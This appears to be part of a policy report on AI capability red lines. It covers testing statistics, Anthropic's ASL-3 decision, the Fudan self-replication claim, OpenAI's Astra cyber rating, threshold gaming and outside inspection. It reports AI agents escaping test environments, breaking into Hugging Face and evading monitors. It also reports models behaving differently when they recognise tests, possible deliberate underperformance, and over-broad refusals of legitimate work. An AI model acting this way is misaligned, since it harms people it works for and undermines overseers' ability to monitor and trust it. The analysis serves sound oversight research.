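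| Trials without a success | Highest true success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Success rates are just as uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues later used a figure of 6 of 10. The true success rate could plausibly be 7 to 65 percent based on the first result and 26 to 88 percent based on the second, so chance alone could explain the difference. Yet the model would have crossed a red line set at a 50 percent success rate under the second result but not the first.

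Tools added after release can make a correct verdict obsolete. A model that succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 90 percent of the time completes the whole attack in 3.4 percent of attempts, and testers who run 30 trials have a 35 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. If a customer then connects the model to software that raises its success rate per step to 95 percent, it will complete the attack in 19 percent of attempts.

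A saturated test can't show that a model hasn't crossed the line, because every new model passes the test. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both benchmarks it used to assess High capability in cybersecurity.

Even a high score needs checking, because the model may have seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 published flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. An attacker might be satisfied with either, but the first part of OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, and recalling an old flaw isn't evidence that a model can find new ones.

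### When to raise the alarm

Tests can't reduce the probability of a crossing to zero, so a developer has to decide how much doubt to accept, and that depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If a false alarm does one unit of harm, a missed crossing does 19, and *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the line, then staying silent has an expected harm of 19*p* and raising the alarm has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Raising the alarm is less harmful when 19*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* exceeds 1/20, or 5 percent. If a missed crossing were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act at 1 percent.

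This is the argument for the "cannot rule out" standard, under which a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model is unlikely to have crossed the line, without waiting for evidence that it likely has. The standard must specify how low the probability of a crossing has to be, because nobody can rule one out entirely.

The probability that a model is dangerous also depends on what testers believed before they started, so two honest teams could reach different verdicts from the same results. Suppose a dangerous model completes an attack in 5 percent of attempts and a safe one never does. A dangerous model would still fail 30 trials in a row 21.5 percent of the time. If the testers began with even odds, 30 failures lower the probability of danger to 0.215 ÷ (0.215 + 1), or about 18 percent, and they should still raise the alarm. If they began at 10 percent, it falls to about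 2 percent and they shouldn't.

More trials would narrow the gap, but they can't make up for weak elicitation. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, and the testers' methods have a 1 in 10 chance of never bringing out a dangerous ability, then the probability that the model is dangerous stays at 9 percent or more however many trials it fails. That is still above the 5 percent limit, and only better elicitation can reduce the probability further.

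To allow for this doubt, testers set the alarm below the level they think dangerous. This safety margin leaves room for measurement error and for improvement before the next test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computation that adjusts for better training methods. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute so that a model just below the alarm at one test would not reach the danger level before the next.

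Faster progress uses up a margin sooner. AISI estimates how long human experts would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI thought in November 2025 that the time needed doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. A developer that tests every six months would need a margin of 1.7 times on the first estimate (2^(6/8)) and 2.4 times on the second (2^(6/4.7)). Models improving at the faster rate would use up the smaller margin in three and a half months.

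Some developers set early-warning thresholds on quick, fairly easy tests and run expensive trials only on models that pass them. This assumes that a model can't do the hard task if it fails the easier one, which may not hold. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular sorted real hacking tasks by how difficult it expected them to be. Astra solved 39 percent of the Hard tasks but 30 percent of the Medium ones, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did slightly better on the Hard tasks. People's sense of what is difficult may be a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

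### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic was an early user of the "cannot rule out" standard. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never applied to a model before. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger as it had for every earlier model.

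Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, or act as though the model had crossed it. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic considered this too close to the level of concern to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, kept the previous level of protection.

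The ASL-3 protections included filters that check conversations in real time for weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, because a thief would have to copy a very large file. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional, and kept the option to withdraw the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

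Anthropic had the burden of proof, but it also judged whether it had met that burden. A second tester with the same data could easily have agreed that the danger wasn't ruled out, because that takes only a reasonable doubt. It would have been much harder to agree that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because "significant" help is as vague as "meaningful" help. But Anthropic had not said how much doubt was too much, so a tester who accepted more doubt could have cleared the model.

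Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to pay for better tests, because it must keep the safeguards in place until it can rule out a crossing. If a regulator had to prove the crossing instead, the developer would benefit from weak tests that find nothing.

OpenAI was still using the precautionary standard for biology in September 2026. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of its four tests for the High level, although OpenAI thought two of those tests might be saturated. The company treated the model as High and said that laboratory trials with people might eventually change that conclusion. If nobody runs those trials, the precautionary classification can stay in place for a long time.

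### The self-replication claim

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models with published weights had copied themselves without human help. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 9 of 10. OpenAI and Google had rated their own leading models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

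The team connected each model to software that let it plan, type commands and read the results, then told it to make a copy of itself on the same computer. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. In 2025 the researchers extended the work to 32 systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

Even ten trials were enough, because one success shows that a model has an ability. The dispute is over which ability the trials showed. The model's files were already on the machine, so it only had to find them and start a second copy, which an engineer can do with a few commands. People who worry about self-replication are mostly concerned about something harder, a model that spreads to computers its developers don't control and can't switch off.

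The IDAIS red line rules out copying without human approval and assistance, which leaves it unclear whether the Fudan models crossed it. The researchers didn't help with the steps, though they did ask for the copy, which looks like approval. But the line concerns what a system can do, and a model that can copy itself when asked presumably could without being asked.

AISI used a more demanding definition in RepliBench, its April 2025 benchmark. RepliBench divides replication into getting money and computing power, copying the model's files out of the developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and staying there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 when the tasks were in their hardest versions. It struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to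 stay on a machine for long. AISI concluded that current models posed no credible threat of self-replication, four months after the Fudan team had announced that models had crossed the line.

Newer models can do more of what self-replication requires. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of two leading models on its replication tests above 60 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the models of 2023. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in the summer of 2026. Escaping was once one of the harder steps, but it looks like much less of an obstacle now. To replicate, an escaped agent would still have to take its own weights with it and find enough chips to run them.

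The Fudan researchers claimed that two models had crossed the self-replication line, so the burden of proof was theirs, and they met it for the line as they defined it. A second team could probably have confirmed their result, since anyone can download the models. That team could also have accepted all the trial results and reached the opposite verdict by using AISI's definition. To prevent such conflicting verdicts, the definition of a self-replication line has to specify where the copy must run, what the model has at the start, and whether an instruction to replicate counts as approval.

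### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Astra received both kinds of verdict within a month, first "cannot rule out" and then a finding that it had crossed the line. The stakes were higher than for Opus 4, because a Critical rating restricts development as well as release. Shortly before, OpenAI agents running a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face's systems, though Astra was not involved.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also began using automated monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted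 as an agent, including in training. The monitors could alert staff to interrupt it.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, but the break-in at Hugging Face was also a cause. After that incident, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks to secure its training systems, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the workloads being monitored. The company doesn't say how long it would have paused for the test results alone.

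The large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Ending the main halt before telling the public about the crossing is consistent with a conditional red line, but it left outsiders no chance to question the safeguards before the run resumed.

#### The evidence for the Critical rating

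Because Astra might have remembered old flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine, all disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text to do it. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it found a way to escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's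 permissions to full control within 12 hours.

A tester who gave up after a day would have recorded a failure on the browser, and stopping at the first success would have meant recording a break-in against a target that was weaker than it seemed.

Irregular tested the same model, Astra, and reported less capability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in database software and mobile phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its own browser test ran with the sandbox switched off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get out.

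One part of OpenAI's threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's experts described success against two hardened products, and Irregular found none. A second tester who took the wording literally could reasonably have stopped at "cannot rule out". Still, Astra's failures in Irregular's tests are weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Although it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, its true success rate could be as high as 35 percent if those seven are a fair sample. OpenAI probably made the right call, but on less evidence than the threshold's wording seems to require.

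#### Release with safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. After declaring the model dangerous without safeguards, the company had to show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is again a claim that something is absent.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model and checks on users' accounts would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

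The company also tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its safety report that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Before the release, AISI had examined how well overseers could follow Astra's reasoning, but it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. So no outside tester had confirmed that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI made the decision itself.

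#### AISI's results

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provided stronger outside evidence on the capability itself. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, which had a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in.

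The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, an improved version, in November and rated it Critical as well.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

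GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, which implies a true success rate there above about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. AISI said the results support the Critical rating for both models. The results are most relevant to the second part of OpenAI's threshold, which covers new kinds of attack that a model carries out when given a general goal, and they fill some of the gap left by Irregular's tests.

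The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a capability test requires. Its results therefore support OpenAI's finding that Astra crossed the line, but they can't show whether the company's safeguards were good enough to justify releasing the model.

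A second tester reached the same verdict as OpenAI, but three months after the public got access to the model. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

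## How thresholds are gamed

Small samples and weak prompting can lead honest testers to the wrong verdict. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and it often controls the model, the test and the schedule. Gaming means changing the test result without changing the danger the test is meant to measure.

Suppose a regulator blocks any model that helps more than 20 in 100 novices complete a stand-in task, and a developer's model helps 25. The developer complies honestly if it removes dangerous material from the training data until the model really is less useful and helps only 15. It games the threshold if it switches to a harder task on which the unchanged model helps only 15. It commits fraud if it counts 25 successes and reports 15. Gaming is often legal, like the creative compliance McBarnet found in company law,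 so prosecutors can do little about it and the people drafting the rules have to address it.

What counts as gaming also depends on the kind of red line. Training the model to refuse the task is honest compliance with a red line on behaviour, but it would be gaming a red line on capability.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, three of which can make a threshold unreliable without anyone trying to cheat.

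*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A measured score is the true value plus some error, so selecting models by score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model whose true success rates on a dangerous task average 20 percent, and the test's random error is as large as the real spread between versions. If both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 10 percent has an expected true rate of 15 percent, because on average half of its distance from the mean is error. If the red line were 12 percent, the developer would probably be releasing a model that had crossed it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, since a statistician can correct for it. But a regulator who sees only the winning score can't do so without data on the other versions.

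*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Computation thresholds have this weakness because lawmakers based them on models whose developers were not trying to stay under a cap. A developer that wants the most capable model possible below 10²⁶ operations will look for unusual designs, for which computation may be a poor guide to capability.

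*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a regulator might order developers to delete from their training data the virology papers behind a test's questions. A model may then score low only because those papers are missing, even though it has learned much the same material from textbooks, so a low score is no longer good evidence that a model knows little virology.

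The variant is *adversarial* if a developer deletes the same papers on its own initiative to pass. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. Someone whose goals differ from the regulator's can cause any of the other three failures on purpose, so a proxy that was a good predictor of danger may stop being one after it becomes a legal threshold.

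### Taxes, cars and chips

Until December 2014, a buyer in England paid 1 percent stamp duty, or £2,500, on a house costing £250,000. If the house cost one pound more, the rate was 3 percent of the whole price, about £7,500. Sales clustered at or just below £250,000, and few took place just above it. Economists call this bunching, and firms do it too. Many French labour rules apply from the fiftieth employee, and Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

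Bunching isn't always gaming, since a company with 49 employees may really have decided to stay small, but it does show how strongly people respond to a cut-off. It also depends on who reports the figure. The economist Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that self-employed Americans bunched at the income where a tax credit for low earners first reached its maximum, while employees, whose wages their employers report, did not. Like the self-employed, AI developers mostly report their own results. But a regulator can spot bunching only among many cases, and developers release only a handful of frontier models a year. A single score just under the line, such as the 1.97 that Claude Opus 4.5 got against a warning level of 2, doesn't prove gaming.

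Volkswagen committed fraud by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

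Nvidia's legal response to US export limits is the closest case to gaming a capability threshold. According to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, the October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both reached 4,800 on a measure of processing performance (trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore needed to reduce only one of the two. It had a strong incentive to do so, because the restrictions put at risk $400 million in quarterly sales it had expected from China, Fortune (2023) reported.

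Nvidia's A800 was a version of its A100 chip with a slower link and virtually no other changes, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. One month after the US export rule appeared, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the chip (Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022)). It later made the H800, a similar variant of the more powerful H100. SemiAnalysis estimated that hundreds of thousands of the two chips were shipped to China.

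US officials concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 they dropped the link-speed test, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Under the new rules, a data-centre chip needed a full licence if it reached 4,800 in processing performance, or if it reached 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Lighter controls began at lower values. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) saw the density measure as a way to stop buyers from assembling many smaller chips. CSET adds that the measure let officials lower the performance limit without restricting old chips and gaming chips.

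After the new rule, Nvidia designed three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, which SemiAnalysis described as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. The consultancy Rhodium Group, however, took the rule as a signal that designing chips for China was no longer worth the effort, because "the rules will catch up".

| Chip | Designed to fit under | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density |
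|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | No limit | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | October 2022 rule | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H20 | October 2023 rule | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

The lighter controls would have applied to the H20 if its performance had reached 2,400, or if its density had reached 3.2 at its actual performance. The 2023 rule no longer measured link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 a link more than twice as fast as the A800's. Even so, the 2023 rule achieved more than the first rule. Nvidia had to give up more than half the A800's processing performance to satisfy it, whereas the A800 had lost little that mattered to satisfy the first.

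### What AI developers can do

AI developers want high scores for marketing and low scores when a model is near a red line. The best-documented manipulation raises scores for marketing, but some of the same methods would also lower them.

A developer can submit a different version of a model for testing from the one it releases, as Meta did in April 2025. It entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and that version came second. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Picking the top scorer from that many variants favours one that scored well partly by chance. A developer trying to stay below a red line would submit a weaker version instead, though no such case is publicly known.

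A developer's safeguards can also cause outsiders to test a weaker system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in one independent index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The safeguards have a good purpose, but they prevent testers with only public access from measuring the capabilities that most red lines cover.

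Developers also have wide discretion over which test counts and what result is too high. In a November 2026 biology exercise, graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce each team's work without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for teams using Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what number would have changed it. He disputed Anthropic's similar decision on automated AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as 3 times. Neither decision is evidence of gaming, but an outsider couldn't distinguish gaming from honest judgement without a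 number fixed in advance.

There is also a documented case of delayed reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. The company said it had already tested the model for safety, so by its account only publication was delayed. A developer could go further and test only an early version of a model, before the last months of training, though this is not a known practice.

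Light elicitation would be the hardest tactic to prove. A developer whose model does badly on a coding benchmark will usually try better prompts and tools. If its model does badly on a test of weapons skills, it can stop without trying them, and every number it publishes will be true. Nobody has shown that a company did this deliberately, but not every policy in METR's comparison committed the company to full elicitation.

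Buyers have avoided hardware thresholds by linking uncontrolled computers into clusters. Splitting an AI system into parts could similarly keep each part below a capability threshold, though this is still only a possibility. Suppose one model can complete the first 16 steps of a 32-step network attack, and another can complete the last 16 if someone gives it a foothold. Each would complete no attacks in ten attempts, but the pair might succeed regularly. The chip rules address the same problem in hardware by adding up the performance of everything on one circuit board. A red line could likewise cover any combination of models and tools that the developer sells or uses together.

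If a red line is triggered only by release, a company could stay within it indefinitely by keeping its strongest model for its own research. Internal use before the tests required for release has been documented, though not as deliberate evasion. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the company concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A red line triggered only by release would have missed the weeks of internal use before that conclusion. OpenAI later introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and a period of restricted use before most staff get access.

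### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests. An honest developer can therefore still publish a misleading result.

In recent evaluations, models often recognized that they were being tested, though the rate varied greatly with the setting. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found this awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the maximum.

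Anthropic examines the model's internals as well as its output. A second model then judges whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the second model found such influence in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The companies count different things, so these percentages can't be used to compare how aware their models are. As cheema points out, Anthropic also gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

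The evidence on how much test awareness affects models' behaviour is mixed. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's awareness of tests had so far had only modest effects. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than its predecessor, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned a test. Unspoken awareness could still have affected both figures.

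*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used one test environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

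A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, while often considering that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the result overstates the danger.

Most of these tests concern behaviour, but for a capability threshold the worry is that a dangerous model could deliberately underperform and look safe. OpenAI writes that when a model reasons about how testers will grade it, its results can be treated like those of a model that saw the test in training. A drafter could turn that into a rule that a low score counts as inconclusive, not as a pass, when the model recognised the test. The drawback is that this would disqualify about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort.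 Anthropic made a similar choice in October 2025, when it withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised all three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but AI developers can run an equivalent check only for some capabilities. They can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary coding work, but they can't let customers try to make a pathogen in order to measure how much the model helps.

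### What the remedies cost

Undisclosed test sets stop developers from preparing for particular questions. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It corrected this in the model's *System Card* (2025), disclosing that it had also used the public test questions. The published scores were still informative because they came from a separate, semi-private set. But someone has to keep writing new questions for undisclosed sets, and outside scientists can't check the quality of questions they can't see. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from making little effort to draw out a model's capabilities or from testing a weak version of it, and a model may recognise that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it.

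Using several independent measures makes a red line harder to game, provided that crossing the threshold on any one of them is enough to trigger it. The 2022 chip rule did not meet this condition. More measures also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of three tests catches half of all dangerous models and wrongly flags one safe model in ten. If their errors are independent, the three together catch 87.5 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.5³) but flag 27 percent of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If the same weak prompting spoils all three tests, the second and third add almost nothing. The H20 also shows that a company can stay within the limits on two measures and improve a third that has no limit. The chip had fast memory, and SemiAnalysis calculated that it would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100.

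Outside testers have less reason than developers to want a low score, but they need staff, secure computers and enough access to the real model. A developer that controls this access can limit what they find. Apollo had only three days with a near-final version of Astra, and the model was aware of being tested. For these reasons, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

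Penalties for deliberate underperformance could deter a developer, but only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. If an early release is worth $500 million and regulators detect one case in ten, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. Regulators must also prove intent, which is harder than it was with Volkswagen, whose software was itself evidence of intent. A developer that stopped improving its test prompts too early can blame a deadline.

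A rule that doesn't depend on intent would be easier to enforce. If an outsider using ordinary methods got a model to cross the threshold within six months of release, the developer would have to apply the required safeguards at once and pay for new tests. This would sometimes punish honest mistakes, but it would give developers a reason to elicit a model's capabilities properly the first time.

Fines will not deter a model from underperforming on purpose, and fining its developer whenever this happened would give the developer a reason not to look for it. It would be better to require developers to look for such behaviour and to penalise them for concealing what they find.

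## Who checks, and what follows a crossing

Most remedies for gaming need someone outside the company to find out what happened and someone with authority to respond. The value of an outside check depends on what the checker may see, who appoints and pays the checker, and who must act on the finding. The developer stays in charge if an inspector can read every internal document but can't stop anything, or if a powerful regulator sees only what the developer submits.

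### When inspection deters a violation

The condition under which a fine deters gaming applies to any violation, and it follows the reasoning of the economist Gary Becker (1968) in *Crime and Punishment*. If a developer gains *G* by secretly crossing a red line and has a probability *p* of paying a penalty *F*, the violation loses money on average when

*p* × *F* > *G*

If crossing a red line gains a company $100 million and the penalty is $1 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 percent for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Doubling the penalty halves the chance required, so a government with few inspectors could in theory rely on very large fines.

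The probability *p* covers every step between the violation and the payment. Suppose inspectors examine half of all models, recognise half of the violations in those models, and report them to a regulator who imposes the penalty in one case out of four. The chance of a penalty is then 6.25 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25), and the expected penalty is $62.5 million, too little to deter the developer. Examining every model would double the expected penalty, but so would imposing the penalty in half of the reported cases, which would probably cost less.

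The penalties now in law are small by this measure. California's Senate Bill 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a company that gained $100 million from a violation would still profit even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is enough to deter a violation worth $100 million if the chance of detection exceeds about 7 percent.

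Fines work badly when the harm is irreversible, because they come after the harm, no company can pay more than it owns, and even a fine that usually deters will not prevent every violation. Fines also fail when a developer believes that winning the race is worth more than any penalty. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic, before going public, was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A tenth of one percent of that market would bring in $30 billion in sales, twenty times the maximum fine in the example. Even certain detection would not deter a company that thinks in those terms. For the most serious red lines, someone therefore needs the power to withhold permission in advance, and checkers have to find the crossing before the release or training run that would do the damage.

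### What the checker may see

Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testers also can't learn much from a copy of the model about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

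In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

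METR used this access to assess how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computation, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Nobody could have applied a threshold on the pace of research by testing a model from outside.

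OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire will study the models' internals, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

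In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics of the programme said that assessors can't read the staff's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees help outsiders find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A more important gap for red lines is that these first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and none of the four organisations has the job of deciding whether a model has reached OpenAI's High or Critical level.

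#### Redactions

Seeing evidence is of limited use to the public if the checker can't publish it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but the company can remove confidential details. In November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

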